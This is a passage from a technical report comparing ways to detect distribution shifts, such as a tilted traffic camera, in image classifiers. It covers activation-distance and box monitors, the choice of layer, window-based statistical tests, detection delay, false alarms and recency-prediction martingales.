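*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measures how far a picture's activations are from those typical of each class. Lee and colleagues argue that abnormal pictures stand out better in the activations than in the "label-overfitted" output. Their basic method uses the activations of the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the class scores. These activations form a list of numbers called a *feature vector*, written $f(x)$ for a picture $x$.

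To set up the monitor, the developers run the classifier on its labelled training pictures. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ pictures, the software computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$. It then computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how much each feature varies around its class average and which features rise and fall together:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}.$$

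For a new picture, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class average and keeps the smallest:

$$D(x) = \min_c\, \bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $D(x)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, exceeds a threshold. The inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in features that normally vary a lot. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, and the class averages are (10, 4) for "bus" and (2, 8) for "cyclist". A frame with features (12, 7) differs from the bus average by 2 and 3, so its squared distance is 2²/4 + 3²/1 = 10. Its squared distance from the cyclist average is 10²/4 + 1²/1 = 26, so $D(x)$ is 10. A second frame at (16, 4) is further from the bus average in a straight line, at 6 units against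 3.6, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 6²/4 = 9, because it differs only in the first feature, which normally varies more.

This distance suits features that form a bell-shaped cloud around each class average, with the same spread for every class. Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such clouds. If the features had this form, the correct class probabilities would follow the softmax formula that the classifier uses. They also found that assigning each picture to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the classifier itself. Neither point proves that the clouds are bell-shaped, and a later statistical test found that they are not always.

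### Distance from the nearest training pictures

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran that test and proposed a monitor that does not depend on the shape of the clouds. It keeps the feature vector of every training picture, scaled to length 1. A new picture's vector is scaled the same way, and its score is the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector:

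$$z = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}, \qquad r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

A new frame with the features (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) after scaling. If the stored vectors are (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distances are 0.28, 0.89 and 0.63. With $k = 2$, the score is the second-smallest distance, 0.63. Using a later neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training picture from making a strange frame look familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

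Setting the threshold requires only normal pictures, as in Kozyra and Reinert's method. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) takes the threshold from the sorted scores of the reference pictures. With 10,000 reference pictures and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest score. Held-out pictures are a safer reference set than training pictures, because a network often fits its training pictures more closely than new normal ones, and a threshold based on training pictures would then cause extra false alarms.

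Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal pictures. Averaged over five collections of unfamiliar pictures, the nearest-neighbour monitor missed 29% and the Mahalanobis monitor missed 38%. The Mahalanobis monitor did better on photographs of house numbers, missing 9% against 28%, but worse on photographs of places, missing 84% against 48%. None of the collections consisted of rotated or translated copies of normal pictures, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better at detecting the rotation or translation caused by a loose bracket.

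### Boxes around known activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) replaces distances with a simple check of ranges. The software runs the classifier on the training pictures and keeps those the classifier labels correctly. For each class, it records the lowest and highest activation of every neuron in a chosen layer. Each class's ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

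When the deployed classifier predicts a label, the monitor looks up the box for that label. If every activation lies within its range, the monitor accepts the label; otherwise it raises an alarm. The pictures of one class may fall into separate groups, such as buses seen from the front and from the side, so the software can group the activations first and draw a box around each group. A picture's activations then only have to fit one of the boxes for its predicted class.

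Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a layer of two neurons and two classes, A and B. Four training examples of class A give the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for B, built from five examples, runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39.

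Their example does not involve rotation, but a small extension shows how the check responds to one. Treat the two inputs as the brightness $l$ of the left half of a tiny picture and the brightness $r$ of the right half. The published numbers fit the formulas

$$v_1 = \max(0,\ 0.8r - 0.2l), \qquad v_2 = 0.3l + 0.6r.$$

Rotating the picture by 180 degrees swaps $l$ and $r$. The four pictures of class A then give these results:

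| Original picture $(l, r)$ | Rotated picture | Activations $(v_1, v_2)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) | inside the box for A |
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.28, 0.48) | outside both boxes |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.20, 0.42) | outside both boxes |
| (0.2, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) | inside the box for B |

The first picture is symmetric, so it has not changed and the monitor correctly accepts it. The second and third trigger an alarm whichever label the classifier predicts. The fourth is now identical to a training picture of class B, so the classifier labels it "B" and the monitor accepts the label, just as it would accept an upside-down printed 6 that produces the activations of a 9.

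Developers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. A 9% enlargement eliminated false alarms in one of Henzinger and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. In the example, enlarging the box by 9% would lower the first limit for A from 0.30 to 0.29 and still exclude the second picture, but enlarging it by 20% would include that picture. Adding rotated pictures to the reference set has a similar effect, because the boxes expand to include them.

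The check is fast, taking a laptop about two seconds for 10,000 digits even with several layers monitored. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a threshold on softmax confidence is also a box check, but one that covers only the output layer and requires the predicted class's confidence to fall between the threshold and 1. They tested their monitor on classes left out of training, not on rotated or translated images.

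### Which layer to monitor

All three monitors can be applied to almost any layer, and the choice can determine whether a geometric change is detectable at all. Suppose an early filter responds to the kerb at the junction and gives these activations along one row of the picture:

0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0

A new cropping step moves the content two places to the right, and the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0. If the fourth activation never exceeded 2 in the reference frames, a box monitor on this layer raises an alarm. A later layer that averages the row gives 1 both before and after the move, so a monitor on that layer can't detect it. In many convolutional networks, the penultimate features come after such averaging. Real networks usually retain some trace of the translation, though possibly a faint one, because of coarse sampling and effects at the image borders.

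Averaging over positions does not hide rotation in the same way, because tilting an image changes which edge filters respond and so changes the averages.

How a monitor summarises a layer also affects which changes it can detect. Lee and colleagues apply their distance to earlier layers too, but they first average each filter's responses over positions to shorten the feature vector. This discards most of the evidence of a translation, even in layers that still contain it. To detect displaced content, a monitor would need to keep at least a coarse grid of positions, such as a separate average for each quarter of the frame.

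If a layer is fully invariant, no monitor can recover the change from it. Write $h(x)$ for the layer's activations and $gx$ for the transformed picture. Full invariance means that $h(gx) = h(x)$ for every picture, so any score $s$ computed from the layer satisfies

$$s(h(gx)) = s(h(x)).$$

If tilting an image doesn't change a layer's activations, a monitor can't detect the tilt from them, even with a larger window, just as it can't detect a quarter-turn from brightness. Layers that receive only these activations don't change either, so the monitor must read an earlier layer or the image itself. Developers who make a classifier insensitive to tilt may therefore also remove the signal that an internal-state monitor would use.

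The best layer varied across experiments on other kinds of change. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated unfamiliar pictures better than the final features did. Combining all layers raised the AUROC of their CIFAR-10 monitor on house numbers from 0.94 to 0.98. In *MAGDiff* (2023), a window-level test on activations detected simulated shifts in handwritten digits in 52% of trials with the last layer and 56% with the third-last. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 45% and 54%. These detection rates are averages over several kinds of shift, including noise, blur and geometric changes.

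A result from lung scans suggests the opposite. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) tested a network that outlines diseased tissue instead of assigning one label. The altered scans had either artificial defects or affine changes, which include rotation, translation, scaling and shear. Features from the middle of the network reached an AUROC of 0.86, while those from the first block reached only 0.21. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that altered scans usually scored as more normal than unaltered ones. Early activations may therefore change when an image moves without getting farther from the reference average.

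Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested which layer works best for detecting artificial defects in medical images. The best layer depended on the type of defect, and they concluded that no single layer or combination of layers is best for all types.

Monitoring several layers reduces the dependence on the choice of any one layer. Henzinger and colleagues accept a picture only if every monitored layer accepts it, and on digits this mainly increased the number of correct warnings. Lee and colleagues add up the layers' scores, with weights learned from validation pictures. According to *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021), choosing the weights on examples of out-of-distribution pictures biases the monitor towards those examples. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to detect any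 unfamiliar picture. It matters less to the traffic office, which is worried specifically about tilts and crops and can make examples from its own frames, provided it keeps black corners out of them.

### Recovering the angle from the features

The strongest direct evidence that internal features contain the rotation angle comes from Qiu and colleagues. They trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes weighted sums of the features, to identify which of nine angles, from 10 to 90 degrees, a picture had been rotated by. The features came from four vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a larger model. The pictures were handwritten characters from 50 scripts, and the test scripts did not appear in training.

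| Encoder | All nine angles | 10° | 50° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.3% | 98.0% | 82.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.3% | 94.3% | 64.1% | 99.8% |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 91.3% | 68.1% | 99.1% |
| SigLIP | 78.3% | 86.5% | 64.0% | 100.0% |

Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. The characters are on a white background and the software filled the empty corners with white, so black corners cannot explain the result.

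However, the probe could compare the features of the original picture with those of the rotated one, while a deployed monitor receives only the rotated picture. A phone service has no upright copy of each user's photograph, and the experiment does not show that a probe could find the angle without one. The junction camera is closer to the test conditions because the office can keep an old frame of the same scene, but the probe would have to ignore changes in the traffic.

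Qiu and colleagues compared each character's features before and after rotation. The features stayed very similar up to about 30 degrees and generally became less similar at larger angles. A distance-based monitor might therefore miss a 15-degree tilt in a single frame even if a trained probe could identify it.

Qiu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one handwritten character was a rotated version of another. It answered correctly 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But a linear probe on features from the model's encoder identified the angle in 83% of cases. The two tasks differ, since the probe never had to reject a different character, but the gap suggests that the model's outputs discard much of the information about rotation in its encoder's features.

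### Evidence from a robot policy

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether activations can be used to predict an error before it happens. OpenVLA is a robot policy, a program that chooses a robot's next movement, and it works from a camera image and a written instruction. Because it is not an image classifier, the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

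OpenVLA attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each under two conditions. It succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. Two monitors were fitted to the activations from the covered runs. One scores each step by where its activations fall along the line between the averages for failed and successful runs. The other uses logistic regression to identify the steps shortly before a failure. Both were then applied, without refitting, to runs in which the camera image was translated and the exposed strip filled with black.

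| Monitor | Covered view, AUROC | Translated view, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | not reported |

*Action disagreement* uses only the policy's outputs. It makes slightly altered copies of an image and measures how much the chosen movements differ. On the covered view, it did no better than guessing. Mahato and Ren did not report it for the translated view, so the study does not show that monitoring activations works better than monitoring outputs under a geometric change.

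Every step in the second column comes from a translated run that ended in failure, and the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks steps near the failure above earlier ones, not how well it detects a translation. The result is therefore modest evidence that a signal learned from one visual fault can warn of errors caused by another.

Mahato and Ren state several limits. They fitted and tested the monitors on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the scores show that the activations separate the steps in hindsight but not whether they would predict failures in new runs. The recorded failure times came from automatic rules that nobody checked by hand. The study covers three of the model's 32 blocks and includes no pixel-only monitor, which might have done just as well. The probe may be responding to poor image quality or to how far the task has progressed.

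Frequent alarms are another problem. Even the monitor with the fewest warnings averaged 3.32 per run with normal images, although its threshold came from those same runs. Some warnings may have been justified, because the policy often fails on normal images too, but an operator would still find that many interruptions hard to accept.

### Is the image at fault, or the model?

Dario and colleagues' objection to signals taken from the classifier applies fully to its internal states. An unusual activation alone doesn't tell the traffic office whether to call a technician or the developers.

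Supporters reply that a classifier's activations are more directly connected to its errors than the pixels are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses this idea to define a model's scope. An input is within scope if the internal representation contains the meaningful features on which the final step has been shown to rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, because a label without its usual supporting features is suspect whether the camera tilted or the network misread an untilted image.

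This reply is convincing for deciding whether to use or discard a label, but it does not help with the repair. For a window of frames, though, the ambiguity is smaller than the objection implies. If nobody has changed the network, a lasting change in the distribution of activations must come from the images, as with outputs. The office can check that the network is unchanged by rerunning a few stored reference frames and comparing the activations with the recorded ones. The objection remains strong for an alarm on a single frame, because an ordinary but difficult picture can produce activations that the training set never did.

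### Access and refitting

An internal-state monitor needs a version of the classifier that returns its activations. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore doesn't meet Sun and Lampert's requirement that a monitor work without access to the internal layers. Some refinements need more access. For example, Lee and colleagues improve their scores by altering each picture slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, and calculating that direction normally requires the network's weights. If the supplier returns only labels and confidences, neither the monitor nor this refinement is possible.

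An operator in that position could compute the same distances on the features of a public network such as DINOv2. This would be an input monitor, because it would not use the classifier's own computation, and so it would not show how the classifier processed the picture.

The monitors need very different amounts of storage. For the CIFAR-10 classifier in Sun and colleagues' test, with 50,000 training pictures and 512 features each, the nearest-neighbour monitor stores 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis monitor stores ten averages and one covariance matrix, about 267,000 numbers. A monitor with one box per class stores 10,240. A small device on a lamp post could hold any of these, but the nearest-neighbour monitor needs more storage with every training picture.

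All three become invalid when the developers retrain the classifier, because retraining can change what a neuron responds to. A neuron that responded to wheels before an update may respond to road markings afterwards, so its old range or average no longer applies. The developers have to keep the reference pictures and run them through the new network to compute everything again, which is work that an input monitor avoids.

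Refitting may not be enough, because a method that suited the old network may not suit the new one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the ranking of detectors depends on how the trained network arranges its features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They cite the example of the Mahalanobis distance, which worked on small datasets, was unstable on ImageNet, and largely recovered once researchers scaled the feature vectors. Their own tests used unfamiliar image collections, not geometric changes, but the traffic office can test for these after each update by tilting and shifting stored frames and checking whether the refitted monitor still raises an alarm.

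## Which monitors detect a geometric change with the fewest images

An input monitor has access to every change in the images, including changes that don't show up in the classifier's outputs at all, as happened on the upside-down conveyor belt. But these changes can be hard to detect, because a picture contains thousands of numbers that also vary with the traffic and the weather. A monitor may need many pictures to distinguish a tilt from that variation, and until it does, the traffic office goes on using wrong labels.

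### Softmax probabilities against pixels

Rabanser and colleagues tested input and output monitors on the same images. They trained one ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs. From each dataset, they kept 10,000 images as the reference set and altered another 10,000 to imitate deployment. Each monitor compared the reference set with 10 to 10,000 of the altered images, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

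Some monitors tested the raw pixels. The others first reduced each picture to one of seven shorter descriptions:

- 32 scores from principal component analysis
- 32 *random projections*, each of which adds and subtracts randomly chosen pixels
- 32 numbers from a trained autoencoder
- 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder, whose weights are still random
- the classifier's ten softmax probabilities
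- the classifier's predicted label
- a domain classifier's guess as to whether the picture is new

Output monitors use the softmax probabilities and the predicted label, and input monitors use everything else on the list. The study included no internal-state monitor. Rabanser and colleagues tried both Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on the lists of numbers. They used a chi-squared test to compare the label counts, and checked whether the domain classifier beat chance on images it had not trained on.

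Their geometric changes combined random rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths:

| Strength | Rotation | Translation | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10° | 5% | 10% |
| Medium | 40° | 20% | 20% |
| Large | 90° | 40% | 40% |

The study applied each change to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. It did not report rotation and translation separately, so the results do not show which is easier to detect, and the zoom may account for some of the alarms.

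The next table compares the share of runs in which each monitor raised an alarm. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests use the softmax probabilities and MMD uses the untrained autoencoder, the best description for each method.

| Change and monitor | 10 pictures | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, softmax | 0% | 23% | 30% | 63% | 70% |
| Small, autoencoder | 17% | 27% | 30% | 47% | 63% |
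| Medium, softmax | 30% | 60% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| Medium, autoencoder | 23% | 37% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Large, softmax | 30% | 70% | 70% | 87% | 97% |
| Large, autoencoder | 30% | 37% | 47% | 77% | 87% |

For the medium change, the output monitor reached 60% with 50 pictures, while the input monitor needed 500. For the small change, the output monitor did no better than the input monitor until the window exceeded 200 pictures. A bracket that has slipped by a few degrees is closer to the small change, so the office can't count on needing only a tenth as many pictures.

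Each percentage is based on 30 runs (two datasets, three affected fractions and five random splits of the data), so 60% and 37% correspond to 18 and 11 runs. That difference alone would be weak evidence, but the output monitor led at every window size for the medium change.

The comparison also changes two things at once, the description and the test. These are the detection rates with 50 pictures, averaged over all the kinds of change in the study, including noise and missing classes:

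| Description | Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 47% | 25% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 27% | 40% |
| Raw pixels | 26% | 22% |

The ranking reverses with MMD, where the autoencoder does better and the softmax outputs give one of the weaker monitors in the study. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and 10,000 images, the softmax outputs detected 79% of the changes and the untrained autoencoder 77%. This fits the idea that input monitors can find most of the changes that output monitors find, but need more images.

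Two of the descriptions did badly in windows of 50 images. The predicted label alone scored 12% because it leaves out the classifier's confidence. The domain classifier scored 11% because half of the images are used to train it, but it reached 67% with 10,000 images.

Changes were much easier to detect when they affected a larger share of the pictures. Averaged over all kinds of change, the softmax monitor with 50 pictures detected 61% of changes that affected every picture and 24% of those that affected one in ten. A tilted camera, which affects every frame, is therefore much easier to detect than a few phones that store pictures sideways.

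Rabanser and colleagues also used COIL-100, a collection of 100 objects photographed from all sides. They took the reference pictures from viewing angles of 0 to 175 degrees and the new ones from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected this difference, although it did not lower the classifier's accuracy, and they detected nothing when the angles were shuffled between the two sets. Turning an object around differs from tilting the camera because it brings new surfaces into view. The slant that the same tests found in MNIST's sixes is closer to a tilt, and it did not lower accuracy either. The tests found it by comparing all the sixes in the two sets, so the result doesn't show that a short window would be enough to detect such a slant.

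### What the 2026 reproduction adds

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment to check their software before using it on shopping data. They ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels and on random projections, and also ran MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average. The largest difference was 14 points, for random projections with ten images.

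The original figures for these input monitors therefore seem sound. But Pullu and colleagues did not repeat the tests on softmax probabilities or autoencoders, so the evidence that the output monitor needs the fewest images still comes only from the first study.

They also grouped the geometric changes by the share of pictures affected, pooling the three strengths. When every picture was affected, the median p-value of both the raw-pixel test and MMD fell below 5% with 200 or more pictures. When half were affected, this took 500 pictures. When one in ten was affected, none of the three tests had a median p-value below 5% at any window size tried.

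Photographs may also need larger windows than digits. When a geometric change was combined with missing classes, all three tests detected the shift every time on MNIST with 1,000 images, but only about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Why discarding information can help

A monitor can do better with ten numbers than with all 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, because every extra number adds random variation, whether or not the tilt affects it.

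Suppose a monitor takes $K$ independent measurements of each picture, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set. A tilt raises the average of one measurement by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone. The monitor averages each measurement over $n$ new pictures, squares the averages and adds them up. MMD combines measurements in a similar way. Without a tilt, the sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2K}/n$. The tilt adds about $\delta^2$, so it stands out by

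$$\frac{n\,\delta^2}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

standard deviations. If the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations, it needs about $n = 3\sqrt{2K}/\delta^2$ pictures. For $\delta = 0.5$, that is about 940 pictures with 3,072 measurements, 96 with 32, and 54 with ten.

Extra measurements hurt the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests less, because the Bonferroni correction raises the detection threshold slowly. By the threshold formula given earlier, finding a gap of the same size takes only about twice as many images with 3,072 measurements as with ten. Having fewer measurements therefore can't explain the whole lead of the softmax probabilities. Principal component analysis also reduces each image, to 32 numbers, yet it detected 30% of changes with 50 images, against 26% for raw pixels. The softmax probabilities probably did better because training had made them respond strongly to the shapes that the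 changes distorted.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, also say that reduction helps because it makes the representation less noisy. Their own monitor reduces each image to whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. It uses the reference set to calculate the smallest share of images that should exceed the threshold, and raises an alarm when the share in a window is lower. It repeats this for several thresholds. On ImageNet, they found this at least as powerful as the softmax tests over a wide range of window sizes, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from not consulting the reference set again for every window.

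All of this assumes that the dimensionality reduction keeps the information that the tilt changes. If it doesn't, no number of images will help. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to name the shape in small black and white pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. It was 100% accurate wherever the shape appeared. When they changed how often shapes appeared at particular positions, tests on the predicted label never detected the change, and tests on the softmax probabilities detected it only in some cases, with large windows. Tests that used principal component analysis or random projections did better.

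Wijaya and colleagues explain that a classifier tends to keep only the information its task requires, and position doesn't help identify a shape. Every position had also occurred in training, so no single image was unusual. The output monitors did much better when the researchers instead moved or distorted the images themselves.

Their own method trains a network to predict the shape's position, size and rotation as well as its name, then tests each of these for a change. After a translation, the horizontal and vertical positions had the highest scores, so the operator would know that the shape's position had changed. The network needs training images labelled with all these properties, which is easy for computer-drawn shapes but laborious for street scenes.

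### Windows of 16 to 64 aerial photographs

None of these experiments included an internal-state monitor. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested several such monitors on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs, then tested them on images of the same classes from two other collections. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these.

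The window-level tests use the features just before the network's last layer. Detection generally improved with window size, but it also depended on the test. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between two distributions, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap. The Cramér-von Mises test detected the shift at a consistently high rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, needed larger windows. These rates count only shifted windows, so a test that raises too many false alarms would also score well.

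The single-image monitors did only moderately well:

| Monitor | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| Largest class score | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 ms |

The Mahalanobis distance separated normal from shifted images best overall. But when both monitors were set to catch 95% of the shifted images, it flagged slightly more normal images than softmax confidence did. It also took about 15 times as long. The extra time would not matter at 25 frames per second, which allows 40 milliseconds per frame, though the classifier also uses some of that time.

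Averaging these weak scores over several images would quickly make the shift easier to detect. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the shift, an AUROC of 0.724 means that the shift raises the average score by about 0.84 standard deviations. Over 16 independent images, that becomes 3.4 standard deviations of the average, compared with 4.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. The internal-state monitor would therefore need fewer images, but only by a few.

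This comparison provides little evidence about geometric changes. The collections differ in geography and acquisition method, and Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate any one cause. Aerial photographs may also have no preferred orientation, in which case rotating them would not be a distribution shift. Every monitor in the study used the classifier's features or outputs, so the study does not compare them with an input monitor.

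### From window size to delay

Operators care more about how long a monitor takes to detect a change than about how many images it needs. A drone that takes two photographs a second fills a window of 16 images in eight seconds and a window of 64 in 32 seconds. Computation adds only milliseconds to this wait.

The delay also depends on when the change happens and how often the test misses it. Suppose a monitor tests separate windows of $N$ pictures, which arrive at a rate of $r$, and detects the change in each full window with probability $\beta$. On average, the bracket slips halfway through a window. If that mixed window raises no alarm, the monitor then needs an average of $1/\beta$ further windows, so

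$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{N}{r}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the traffic office tests one frame every ten minutes, or 144 a day, to keep the frames reasonably independent. Using the detection rates for the medium change in *Failing Loudly* as $\beta$, and a false-alarm rate of 5% per window, gives:

| Monitor | Window | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
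|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50 | 18 hours | 7 days |
| Autoencoder | 50 | 27 hours | 7 days |
| Softmax | 1,000 | 11 days | 139 days |
| Autoencoder | 1,000 | 13 days | 139 days |

These figures are rough because the detection rates average over cases in which only some of the images changed. Still, window size matters far more than the choice of monitor. With a small window, a monitor detects the tilt within about a day, but it also raises a false alarm every week that sends a technician to a camera that hasn't tilted.

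### Testing again and again

False alarms add up because the monitor tests repeatedly. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in $m$ independent tests is $1 - 0.95^m$. The 50-image monitor runs about 20 tests a week, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is about 64%.

*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) reports a similar problem with a digit classifier. One method of repeating an ordinary t-test as images arrived had a false-positive rate of 58%. Another had almost no false positives but was extremely slow to detect the change. The problem is not always so severe. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which used tabular data instead of images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had consistently few false alarms over 30 days. MMD also had few, but with its default settings it detected almost none of the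 real changes.

The office could apply the Bonferroni correction to time as well as to measurements. A year contains about 1,050 windows of 50 pictures. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, a monitor that tests only the confidence would have to raise its required gap from 0.19 to 0.33. Detecting a given gap would take almost three times as many pictures. The office would also have to fix the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a camera that may stay up for ten years.

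A monitor can also test after every image, using a window that drops its oldest image each time it adds a new one. Successive windows then share nearly all their images, so their results are correlated, and if one window raises no alarm, the next is unlikely to raise one either. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) point out in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* that a threshold meant for a single test then produces fewer false alarms than the operator was willing to accept and makes detection slower than necessary.

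Cobb and colleagues simulate the stream by drawing images from the reference set and choose thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step. They note that one earlier method often went orders of magnitude longer between false alarms, on average, than intended, so it took much longer to detect real changes. Their method works with any measure of distance between two sets, so an operator could use it with pixels, outputs or activations.

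### Neighbouring frames

These calculations assume that the images are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. At 25 frames per second, 50 frames cover two seconds. If a lorry stops in front of the camera, it appears in all 50, and the monitor compares them with a reference set that may cover months of traffic. The frames then differ from the reference set even though nothing is wrong with the camera's bracket.

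The effect on an average is easy to estimate. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of neighbouring frames, and suppose the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further frame. Then $n$ frames carry about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.98$, a window of 500 frames is worth about five. Taking only every 100th frame lowers the correlation between neighbours to $0.98^{100}$, or about 0.13, and 500 such frames are worth about 380. They take 33 minutes to collect instead of 20 seconds.

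Even this is too optimistic for a street camera, because daylight changes over hours, so a 33-minute window at dusk still differs from a reference set that covers the whole day. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a continuous test that stays valid when the deployment data keep drifting. But the test tracks the classifier's errors, so it needs correct labels, which the traffic office does not have.

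### Guessing which picture is newer

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor and need no labels. If nothing has changed, nobody can tell a new picture from an old one except by luck. Their monitor works as follows:

1. The software sets aside some of the reference data at random. It divides the rest into an older and a more recent part and trains a small neural network to tell which of two items is more recent.
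2. When a new item arrives, the software pairs it with a random item from the data it set aside, shuffles the two, and has the network guess which is newer.
3. It updates a running score, which starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54.
4. If the score reaches 100, the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise, the new item joins the recent data, the network trains a little more, and the process repeats.

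After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were correct, the score is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

For example, three correct guesses and one wrong one give a score of 1.68. When the network is only guessing, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1, so the expected score doesn't change. Such a process is called a *martingale*. Doob proved that a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, so the false-alarm probability is at most 1% however long the monitor runs.

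Raising an alarm takes at least 13 correct guesses. If the network is right 80% of the time, the score reaches 100 after about 26 guesses on average. In experiments with simulated aircraft taxiing and a free-flying robot, Luo and colleagues detected every shift before it caused a failure, up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method.

This version of the score has trouble detecting weak changes. If the network is right less than about 62% of the time, the score tends to shrink. Multipliers closer to 1 would help. With 1.2 and 0.8, the score would reach 100 after about 230 guesses if the network were right 60% of the time.

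The guarantee requires that, without a shift, every order of the data is equally likely. Consecutive video frames fail this condition because the network could identify the newer frame by the evening light. Luo and colleagues therefore treat a whole episode, such as one aircraft's run along a taxiway, as a single item. The traffic office could treat each day as one item, but it would wait at least 13 days for an alarm. A phone service receives pictures from many separate users and could collect 13 items in seconds. But if only one new picture in a thousand arrives sideways, orientation reveals the newer picture in only one pair in a thousand, and the network's accuracy stays at about 50%.

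## Whether an alarm means that the classifier is failing

Suppose the monitor at the junction raises an alarm and a technician confirms that the camera's bracket has slipped. The monitor correctly detected a change in the frames, but the traffic office still has to decide whether to trust the classifier's labels until someone straightens the camera. Some researchers want a monitor to report every change in the images, while others want an alarm only when the classifier is making mistakes.

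### Four cases

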